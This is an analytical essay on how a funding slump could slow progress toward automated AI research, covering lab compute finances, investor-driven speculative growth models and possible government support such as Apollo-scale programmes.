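Suppose more compute gives AI two doublings of effective training compute a year, and better algorithms give it another two. The total is four doublings, or a 16-fold gain. If compute growth then halves, there are two possibilities:

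| | From compute | From algorithms | Total doublings a year | Time to gain 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 years |
| Algorithms are independent of compute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 years |
| Algorithms depend on compute growth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 years |

So the same fall in funding causes a delay of either one year or three. These starting values are fairly realistic. The compute of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, which forecasts slower growth after that date. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Both rates are about 1.8 doublings a year, although the range for algorithms is very wide, from about twofold to 37-fold.

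A temporary slump would cause a much shorter delay. If compute growth halved for two years and then recovered, AI would lose two doublings in the independent case and four in the dependent one. At four doublings a year, those are delays of six months and a year, respectively. Telecom venture funding stayed low for much longer than two years, so a quick recovery isn't guaranteed.

Which row is closer to the truth depends mainly on how well automated researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance they can, though Forethought describes it as a rough research note. If automated researchers doubled the contribution of algorithms from two doublings a year to four, the total would be five even with the slowdown in compute, which is faster than before funding fell.

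### Which happens first

A fall in funding can prevent that kind of speedup only if it affects the laboratories in time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time". An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but without a better model it soon runs out of useful changes. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce results. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

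These times are long or short compared with the ways in which money can run out:

| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Train a new leading model | 3 months |
| Lose rented compute after notice | 3 months under some of Anthropic's contracts |
| Receive a large order of chips | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Wear out the existing chips | 5 years |
| Cut wages and consumption enough to hurt AI sales | Probably several years |

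Forethought considers it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Once they reach some minimum length, progress may still be very fast, but it stops accelerating. The minimum matters a lot for a laboratory racing against a fall in funding. Suppose the first round takes six months, each round doubles the AI's abilities, and new chips keep arriving for 18 months after orders fall. If rounds never get shorter, the laboratory completes three, for an eightfold gain. If each round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of three months, it completes five, for a 32-fold gain. With a minimum of one month, it completes ten, for a gain of about 1,000-fold.

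A chip shortage could also lengthen the rounds, since the same training run takes about twice as long on half as many chips. Forethought suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. Those figures would also help outsiders judge how much delay a slump could cause.

The effect of a fall in orders depends on how close AI already is to automating research. Suppose again that new chips keep arriving for 18 months, and that compute growth halves after that. If AI gains four doublings a year until then, it reaches automated research after this many years:

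| Doublings still needed | No fall in orders | Algorithms independent | Algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.2 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the fall in orders comes too late to affect the start of the software loop, though the loop might still need more chips later. In the last row, the fall delays automated research by one to three and a half years.

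A cash crisis at a laboratory could slow its research much sooner, because a laboratory that can't pay its bills may lose its rented chips within months. That could happen before the loop speeds up, even if automated research is only a year away. But other laboratories could take over the chips, so the industry as a whole would lose less time than that laboratory would.

Of the possible causes of a fall in funding, lost wages would probably take effect last. Even in CitriniResearch's scenario, AI companies are still selling well after about two years of layoffs. By then, AI would probably also be doing much of the work at AI laboratories, since they were among the first to hand their coding over to it. Lost wages could reduce funding before research is automated if office work turned out to be much easier to automate, for example because research needs better judgment about which experiments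 to run.

If this autumn's fall in chip makers' shares does lead to smaller orders, the resulting shortage of new data centres would start to affect laboratories between late 2027 and late 2028. METR sees no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If it is right, laboratories could have about a year of faster research before a slump in orders that began now slowed the growth of their compute.

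## Private funding that does not depend on current sales

A laboratory whose sales fall can keep its research going without government help. It can give researchers the chips that used to serve customers, use a parent company's other profits, raise money from investors who expect profits later, or use its own AI to make money in trading, medicine or some other business. Companies already rely heavily on parent companies and investors. There is much less evidence of them moving chips from customers to researchers or using their own AI to make money in other businesses.

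### Moving compute from customers to research

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Dropping every customer would have roughly doubled its research compute. The cost of doing so depends on the price of the compute and how much customers pay to use it.

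In the Anthropic chip deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than one gigawatt of chips. Epoch AI identified another $15.2 billion in loans for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres to house such chips. Together, these loans suggest a price of roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. If the chips must pay for themselves in five years and the buildings in ten, a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, including interest and running costs.

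Customers pay more than that, but how much more varies a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*, OpenAI earned $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on compute for customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in $1.50. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. That works out at almost $7 of revenue per dollar, though this ratio is too high because it leaves out the share of sales that cloud providers keep.

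Now take a laboratory that rents two gigawatts and uses one of them for customers. In billions of dollars a year:

| Compute moved to research | Research compute | Revenue at $1.50 per dollar | Revenue at $7 per dollar | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 GW | 15 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 7.5 | 35 | 20 |
| 1 GW | 2 GW | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Moving half a gigawatt from customers to researchers gives the researchers 50% more compute and costs the laboratory $7.5 billion or $35 billion in sales. Renting another half gigawatt would cost $5 billion. So while customers are paying, a laboratory has little reason to take chips away from them unless it can't rent more. These sales figures are averages, and they exaggerate the loss because a laboratory would first take chips from the users who pay least. OpenAI has around a billion users, most of whom pay nothing.

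If the customers have already left, researchers can use their chips without giving up revenue, but the $20 billion bill is still due. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a projected $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to the filing. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers were under contract to pay it only about $10.8 billion in the future, and Kahn notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

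Anthropic could pay for its compute for a little over two years with no revenue, if it had no other expenses. Its cash and credit at the end of September, plus the $81.3 billion that CBS News reported from its share sale, come to about $228 billion. This would last longer if Anthropic lost only part of its revenue, but it also has to pay its staff.

Anthropic might not be able to keep all of its chips for that long. Between May and October 2026, it arranged to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement from May worth $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can stop paying part of its bill, but SpaceX can also take the chips back to train its own model, Grok.

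Moving compute also provides only a one-time gain. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, six months of ordinary growth would match the doubling it would get from dropping every customer, and less than four months would match the 50% gain in the table.

So far, companies have mostly moved compute away from research. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research in 2024 than in 2025. SpaceX rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and The Information found AI start-ups trying to rent out servers they didn't need. Apparently these companies would rather have the rent than more experiments, which fits Amodei's view that extra research compute soon stops helping much. But they could still find someone to rent to. In a deep slump, nobody might want to rent the chips, and research would then be the best use for them.

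### Profits from other businesses

A laboratory inside a large company may not need AI customers. In October 2026, Meta had a leading closed model, Muse Wonder, and a weaker one that anyone could download. Patience (2026) writes in *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter that the company "makes no money directly from either". Advertising revenue funds both models. Some of the research improves the systems that choose which ads and posts people see, so Meta does benefit from it commercially.

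Google and Meta also have chips that their AI laboratories don't use. At the end of 2025, Google was running chips equivalent to about 4 million Nvidia H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of those. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million, though some may not have been running yet, and its laboratory used about 1 million. If either company gave its laboratory all its chips, research could expand quickly without new purchases. But Google would have to shut down the businesses that pay for the research, because about half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business and it uses much of the rest to choose ads and videos.

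A parent company can cover a laboratory's shortfall for as long as it stays profitable and willing. If outside investors expect poor returns from AI, the parent's managers can keep funding the laboratory if they disagree. This funding offers much less protection against a spending slump when the parent depends on ads, since advertisers cut back when people stop buying their products. Suppose a company earns $100 billion from ads, needs $60 billion to run its existing business and spends the remaining $40 billion on AI. If ad revenue falls by 10% and the other costs stay the same, the AI budget falls by 25%.

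Shareholders might prefer to have the money themselves. At Meta they can't force a payout, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. They can sell their shares, but a company that funds itself from its own profits can tolerate a low share price. Once it needs outside money, it has to offer terms that investors will accept. Alphabet and Meta, which both had negative free cash flow, were at or near that point by October 2026.

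It's hard to say how much spending investors would tolerate after that, but profits from older businesses can't support the recent growth for long. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, it would be 14 times as large in five years, and no advertising business grows nearly that fast. A parent company can therefore pay for a large, steady research budget through a slump more easily than for one that keeps growing this fast.

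### Raising money on future profits

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres and chips. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply in 2026. Lenders were therefore willing to finance compute based on expected sales.

The lenders did want some protection. Broadcom backs most of the debt for the chips, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses on the data centres if Fluidstack, the company that leases them for Anthropic, stops paying rent. In effect, the profits of older companies support the loans. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require almost $700 billion.

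A laboratory that borrows doesn't need sales today, but its payments begin soon after the chips arrive. Selling shares is safer because the laboratory never has to repay the money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can't easily make the company change course. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of the business plan is to complete the research loop, so investors could have learned what they were paying for. The company still needs investors' approval whenever it wants to sell more shares.

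Such investors may not be foolish to pay high prices before the profits arrive. In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero models what he calls speculative growth, in which high share prices help create the profits that justify them.

In the model, workers spend all their wages, and owners save a larger share of their wealth's income as they get richer. When AI takes over work, income moves to the owners, so saving rises and owners accept a lower return on the next investment.

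AI stops the return on new capital from falling as it usually would. A tenth oven is of little use to a bakery with two bakers, but if some of the new capital can do a baker's work, it can operate the extra ovens. This effect lasts until AI has taken over all the work it can do.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Here AI starts taking over work at a capital stock of 150 and runs out of new work at 300:

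| Capital stock | What capital earns | What owners require |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 150 | 12% | 14% |
| 200 | 12% | 12% |
| 300 | 12% | 10% |
| 400 | 9% | 9% |

The economy can settle at 100, with little capital and no AI, or at 400, with a lot of both. It can't stay at 200, because after a small push up or down it would keep moving in the same direction.

To get from 100 to 400, the economy has to pass through 150, where capital earns 12% and owners want 14%. An investor who looked only at current earnings wouldn't build anything at that point. But investors who expect the economy to reach 400 also expect the price of capital to rise along the way, and a gain of at least 2% a year makes up the difference, so they bid up share prices. Once a data centre is worth more on the stock market than it costs to build, companies build more of them, and the economy moves towards 400 as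 the investors expected.

Economists call the ratio of market value to building cost Tobin's q. In Caballero's model, it controls investment directly:

growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

where ψ measures how strongly companies respond to share prices and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Say ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10%. With q at 1.65, capital grows by 15% a year. If investors lose confidence and q drops to 1, a fall of about 39%, companies stop building altogether and capital shrinks by 10% a year. The technology hasn't changed, but the pessimists turn out to be right, because the economy now heads back towards 100.

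This differs from an ordinary bubble, where prices have no chance of being justified. It also puts a laboratory that depends on such prices at risk, since a change in investors' mood can cut off its funding even while its research is going well.

The good outcome can also disappear for more concrete reasons. Caballero discusses three, all of which raise the return that capital has to earn: government deficits that absorb savings, lenders who charge AI companies more, and equipment that becomes obsolete faster. The unsupported part of Anthropic's chip debt pays 2.75 percentage points more than the largest supported part. If we add 2.75 points to the returns owners require in the table, they require 12.75% at a capital stock of 300, but capital earns only 12% there. The economy can then no longer settle at a capital stock of 400.

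Better AI, by contrast, could eliminate the low outcome. If AI raised the flat part of the earnings column from 12% to 17%, capital would earn more than owners require all the way up to the high outcome. Pessimism could still slow investment, but it could no longer send the economy back to where it started. So a laboratory's best protection against a crash may be to make its AI much more productive before investors lose confidence. Chip research has a mixed effect, because better chips also make existing ones obsolete sooner.

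Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's share prices fit the model. The model shows how investors' optimism can overcome a period of poor returns, but it assumes away the danger that lost wages will leave companies without buyers, which is a more serious problem for the question of demand. Workers in the model lose income, but companies can still sell everything they make because whatever the owners save pays for new capital. In Imas's island economy, the same shift of income from workers to owners causes the slump.

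### Why expecting fast growth makes money more expensive

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. To persuade them, borrowers have to offer higher interest. In Caballero's model, the rate is

R = ρ + g − θc

where ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of owners' consumption, and θc represents the pleasure that rich people get from wealth itself, which makes them save more. Ignore that last term for a moment and let ρ be 2%. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 4%. If people expect it to grow by 10%, the rate is 12%.

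A jump like that sounds fatal for an industry that borrows so much. But because chips wear out quickly, most of each payment on them goes towards the original price, not the interest. These are the yearly payments on a loan of $100:

| | At 5.75% | At 12% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, paid off in 5 years | $23.60 | $27.70 | 18% |
| Building or power plant, paid off in 20 years | $8.50 | $13.40 | 57% |

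A laboratory that couldn't afford 18% more for chips would probably be in financial trouble anyway. High interest rates would hurt power plants and chip factories more, and would affect research later, when the laboratory needed somewhere to install its next chips.

The effect of higher interest rates on share prices depends on who benefits from the growth. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate forever, its value is this year's profit divided by the difference between the interest rate and that growth rate. When profits grow by 2% and the interest rate is 4%, each dollar of profit is worth $50. If rapid growth raises profit growth to 10% and the interest rate to 12%, each dollar is still worth $50. But if a company's profits keep growing by only 2%, each dollar is worth just $10. So higher rates needn't make it harder for AI laboratories to sell shares, as long as their own profits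 grow along with the economy. Selling shares would be harder if most of the gains from AI went to their customers, or if competitors kept pushing prices down.

However, in Caballero's simulation, interest rates stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only once the owners have become rich enough to save a lot. Outside funding is therefore most expensive while laboratories still depend on it.

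Interest rates already seem to affect AI companies. Patience reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them, struggled in October 2026 as rates rose. This shows that an AI company can have trouble with funding for reasons unrelated to its customers. It doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, since rates can also rise because of inflation or government borrowing.

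### Using AI to make money instead of selling it

If AI became good enough to run a business, a laboratory could use it to run its own businesses instead of selling access to it. The laboratory wouldn't have to wait for cautious companies to finish their security checks. It could also keep its best model secret, which would make the model harder for competitors to copy.

For now, this is mostly speculation. Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a small drug discovery company, but that is hardly a source of funding. Laboratories use their own AI heavily for research and coding, which saves money but doesn't bring any in.

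An internal business would also use chips that could otherwise serve customers. To match what its customers were paying in early 2026, a laboratory like Anthropic would need to earn almost $7 from each dollar of compute. OpenAI would have needed $1.50 in late 2025. In a slump, a laboratory would give up less customer revenue by using its chips this way, so an internal business becomes more attractive just when the laboratory needs one.

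Trading depends least on ordinary customers. Suppose an AI finds that a certain kind of share is usually priced 1% too low after companies publish their results. If only one firm knows this, it might make $10 million a year. If the laboratory sells the AI to a second firm, the two firms bid against each other, the gap shrinks to 0.5%, and they share $5 million. A laboratory could therefore make more by trading with the AI than by selling it to traders.

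Trading profits are limited because they come from other people's losses. If all the world's trading firms together take in around $200 billion a year, which is a rough guess, Anthropic would need about half of that to cover its compute obligations through 2030. Other laboratories would compete for the same profits. Trading could fund a modest research programme in a slump, but it couldn't pay for compute that keeps multiplying.

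Drug discovery could eventually bring in much more money, but a five-year lease on AI chips would run out long before most new drugs won approval. A laboratory could sell the rights to a promising drug earlier, but the price would depend on how much patients, insurers and governments were likely to spend on it. Public health budgets might hold up fairly well in a slump, which would make medicine a more reliable source of revenue than most products.

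Accounting is an example of an ordinary business. Suppose clients pay an accountant $100, and the accountant spends $20 of it on AI. A laboratory that opened its own accounting firm could collect the whole $100, spend $40 on staff, offices and insurance, and have $60 left for compute and research, three times what it gets from selling AI to the accountant. If falling wages then closed half of the shops and restaurants that needed accounts, the $60 would drop to $30, even if the laboratory also halved its other costs. The laboratory would still have more money than before it went into accounting, but it would be just as exposed to the slump, and other accountants might stop buying AI from a company that was taking their clients.

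## State and sovereign funding

A government can pay for AI research with money from taxes and borrowing. If it pays a laboratory to run experiments, the laboratory doesn't need customers or profit-seeking investors to fund them. But most public support for AI only lowers the cost of private funding or protects lenders from losses. A laboratory with this kind of support still has to earn enough to pay its bills.

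### What each kind of support does

| Form of support | What it does | Does the laboratory still need sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Replaces demand | Not for the research it covers |
| State-owned compute | Replaces demand | Not if the laboratory can use it for free |
| Military and intelligence purchases | Replace demand | Yes, but only to the state |
| Loan guarantee | Absorbs lenders' losses, which lowers the cost of capital | Yes |
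| Equity stake bought with public money | Lowers the cost of capital and absorbs part of any loss | Not at first |
| Investment by a sovereign wealth fund | Same as an equity stake, but the fund usually wants a return | Not at first |

If a laboratory borrowed $10 billion for chips and repaid it over five years, its yearly payment would be $2.54 billion at 8.5% interest. A government guarantee that cut the rate to 5.75%, roughly the difference that Broadcom's promise made in the Anthropic chip deal, would lower the payment by 7%, but the laboratory would still have to find $2.36 billion a year.

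If the laboratory fails anyway, the government pays the lenders, not the researchers, and the laboratory's research stops.

A government equity stake gives a laboratory more time, but only if the government pays for the shares, because shares given away raise no money for research.

### What Washington has paid for

The main federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research. More than 15 agencies have together committed more than $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of this money comes from future budgets. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that the Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

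The sums awarded are much smaller. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced just over $320 million, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three days. The department later invited applications for another $294 million, and most of the money for both rounds came from its regular budget, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*.

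Some of the support in the Genesis Mission goes from the AI industry to the state. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits and access to AI models.

The government has asked Congress to fund its own computing power. The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum programme in 2027, partly for AI supercomputers. The programme received no funding in 2026. The military requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

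| Programme | Amount ($ billion) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, first awards | 0.32 | Awarded |
| Genesis Mission, next round | 0.29 | Applications invited |
| Genesis Mission, all agencies | More than 5 | Announced |
| Energy Department AI and quantum programme | 1.2 | Requested for 2027 |
| Military AI infrastructure | 4.2 | Requested for 2027 |

Some of these amounts overlap, so they can't be summed. The $5.4 billion in the last two rows would buy only about 0.12 gigawatts of data centres and chips at the price implied by the Anthropic deal, $45 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The four largest technology companies planned about $740 billion in capital expenditure for 2026.

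Not all of the requested money would be extra funding for science, either. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy asked for $1.1 billion less for its Office of Science, while making AI a priority there. That reduction would nearly offset the $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum programme.

Military purchases could become much larger. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* includes a request for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon wants nearly $55 billion for a new group that develops drones and autonomous weapons. But much of this money would go to drone makers, and an AI laboratory would get only what those companies or the military spent on its models. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic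 currently spends about that much on compute every two days. Intelligence agencies keep most of their purchases secret, so actual government sales may be higher than the public figures.

### The dispute over guarantees

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she wanted a government "backstop" or "guarantee" for the company's infrastructure loans, according to ITPro's *'Governments should not pick winners or losers'*. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

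OpenAI then looked for a private guarantee. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion. Nvidia's guarantee would let the developer borrow on better terms. A month later, Nvidia had cut its offer from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

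The government still has a part in the Ohio project because it controls the site's power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helps decide which company gets the power. Access to it may be worth more than a cheap loan to a laboratory that can't find electricity, but the laboratory would still need revenue to pay for the site.

A guarantee costs a government nothing until a borrower fails, which makes the risk easy to underestimate. Suppose a government guarantees $120 billion of debt for each of five laboratories. Each has a 10% chance of failing, and lenders would recover half their money from any laboratory that failed. On average, the government would pay $30 billion. But a collapse in demand for AI could ruin all five at once, and the government would then owe $300 billion.

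### State stakes in AI companies

Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories but said he "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The model is the government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel, on which Trump says it has made about $60 billion. The government bought those shares with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out.

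OpenAI's Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to an American sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The fund could pay dividends to citizens, but giving away shares would bring the companies no money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has more reason to rescue it. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

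### Support that costs no public money

By late 2026, much of the argument was about rule changes. On 1 December, Congress approved a law that speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and pipelines (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*). The AI Now Institute calls the law a "backdoor bailout" in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

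Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) make the case in more detail in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. They distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser regulation or tax relief. They concede that the bill doesn't charge taxpayers for a rescue.

"Bailout" seems like the wrong word for faster permits. Blum reports that the law is meant to make data centre developers pay for their own power. Permits help a company that has customers and is waiting for electricity, but they do very little for one with idle chips. A better example, from Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, is the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data centre debt from rules on packaging and selling loans. The exemption could lower the cost of capital, but it could also spread losses to more investors, who might then ask for their own rescue.

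Politicians can also influence share prices. According to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026), Trump intervened in November to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. If Caballero's model of speculative growth is right, reassuring investors in this way could keep construction going for a while. It wouldn't do much for a laboratory that had run out of cash.

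### China, the Gulf and Europe

China's government supports the supply of chips as well as their use. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. These figures are what the funds may invest over time, since shareholders pay in registered capital over several years. Together, the two funds equal a little less than one month of the four American companies' planned capital expenditure. State banks and state-owned telecom companies also finance data centres, so the funds are only part of China's public support.

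Both funds buy shares in companies, which lowers the companies' cost of capital. Compute vouchers come closer to replacing revenue from customers. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers to cover part of what companies pay to rent computing power. A start-up with no revenue still has to find money for the rest.

In the Gulf, most of the money comes from investment funds. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI and was one of the first four equity investors in Stargate. Stargate's headline figure of $500 billion is the planned cost of the whole project, not what MGX has paid. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025 to build data centres and develop models.

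The European Union has the widest gap between plans and finished projects. In February 2025, the European Commission said it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, much of it from private investors, including €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, cost about €500 million and has around 24,000 Nvidia chips. At the end of that year, Google was running the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, well over 100 times as many. Public funding for JUPITER replaces commercial demand, because scientists can use the machine without earning anything from their results, but AI researchers share it with climate scientists and physicists.

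### What an Apollo programme would buy today

Governments have paid for much larger research programmes than these. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the efforts to build the atomic bomb and to land people on the Moon. At their peaks, each cost 0.4% of American GDP in a year. The United States now has a GDP of about $32 trillion and federal spending of about $7.4 trillion, so the same shares would come to:

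| | Peak share of GDP | Same share today | Peak share of federal spending | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $128 billion | 1.0% | $74 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% | $128 billion | 2.2% | $163 billion |

With $128 billion a year, a government could cover the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the year starting October 2026 and have $57 billion left for other laboratories. It could instead pay for about 13 gigawatts of compute, at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt a year, which is almost seven times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. A programme of this size could therefore keep AI research going without customers.

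A government budget of $128 billion a year couldn't keep up with the recent growth in compute spending for long. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and if that kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $128 billion in about ten months. After that, research compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, unless the government kept increasing the budget.

The total cost of the lunar effort is also comparable to private AI commitments. Dreier, who compiled the costs for the Planetary Society, puts the whole effort at $28 billion. The same share of GDP would have been $717 billion in 2020 and would be about $1.1 trillion today. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, at $900.9 billion, are already more than 80% of that.

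The government was the customer for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. It wanted a bomb and a Moon landing, and neither had to make a profit. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with the energy research that followed the oil crisis of 1973, which needed private companies to buy its results. One energy programme, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, was supposed to support projects too risky for industry. It closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it ran into other problems.

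The effect of weak demand on public AI research depends on what the government wants from it. A government that wants AI for codebreaking or weapons can use the results itself, but if it mainly wants economic growth, weak demand is a problem because the research has to lead to something that companies and households will buy.

### How long a government can ignore returns

A government can fund projects that don't make a profit, but it still needs tax revenue. Suppose it taxes wages at 25% and profits at 15%. If the labour share of income falls from 60% to 50%, with profits making up the rest, tax revenue drops from 21% to 20% of income. In a $32 trillion economy, that is a loss of $320 billion a year, or two and a half times the Apollo-size budget.

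An economy that is 5% larger would make up the difference. In a supply-side boom, a government could therefore keep funding research even as wages fell, and it could also tax profits more. A slump is more dangerous because, if output also fell by 7%, the loss would grow to about $770 billion and the government would have more unemployed people to support.

Borrowing could cover the gap for a while. Federal debt held by the public is about equal to a year's GDP, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would eventually add roughly $320 billion a year to the government's costs. As in the private market, expectations of fast growth could cause such a rise. But in an ordinary slump, interest rates fall, so the government can borrow more cheaply just as laboratories are losing customers. In that respect, public money can replace lost sales in a slump better than private money can.

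However, less of the federal budget is easy to redirect now than in the 1960s. Mandatory spending, which mostly goes to social insurance, health care and retirement, has grown as a share of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context*. An AI programme would have to compete with those payments or add to the deficit.

### Would voters accept it?

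Stan reports a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large technology companies, not taxpayers, to rescue AI companies that fail. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to reject public funding for a rescue under any circumstances.

Conservatives object too. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the situation to the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009, which helped to start the Tea Party movement. But opposition might not prevent a rescue. In 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion for banks about two weeks after the administration asked for it. However, savings and payments depended on the banks, and it would be harder to argue that a laboratory's experiments were as urgent, so a government might rescue its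 lenders and let the laboratory close.

Even a popular programme can lose its funding early. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Funding for the Manhattan Project and the energy programmes also rose and fell rapidly. The software loop could need steady funding for longer than these programmes had it if automated research turns out to be hard.

Politics can quickly affect state funding. The military's $4.2 billion request for AI infrastructure, for example, would be funded entirely through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. A party can do this alone only while it controls both chambers of Congress, and a new Democratic majority takes its seats in January 2027.

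### Chips and investment funds

At $45 billion per gigawatt, $128 billion would buy about 2.8 gigawatts of new data centres and chips. But if chip factories were already sold out, the government would mostly take chips from other buyers, and total research compute might hardly change until new factories opened four or five years later. A slump would solve this problem, because the government could rent idle chips at low prices. China is more constrained, because American export controls stop it from buying Nvidia's best chips.

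Sovereign wealth funds can wait longer than other investors for a return, but they still want one. A Gulf fund invests so that its country will have an income when oil revenue declines. If it concludes that AI companies will never be profitable, it has much the same reason as an American pension fund to stop investing in them. It may also have less to invest during a worldwide slump, because oil prices tend to fall then.

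Sovereign funds are also limited by their size. The Saudi fund has assets of roughly $900 billion, much of it in companies and building projects that it couldn't sell quickly. Even if it put a tenth of that into paying Anthropic's compute bills, the $90 billion would last about 15 months. A sovereign fund could help one laboratory through a bad year or two, but paying for a whole industry's growth would require profits.

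### Rivalry and war

Nearly all of these limits would loosen if a government thought it might lose a war. The Manhattan Project went ahead even though it cost $2.2 billion, 15 times the original estimate of about $148 million. In February 1944, leaders in Congress gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it.

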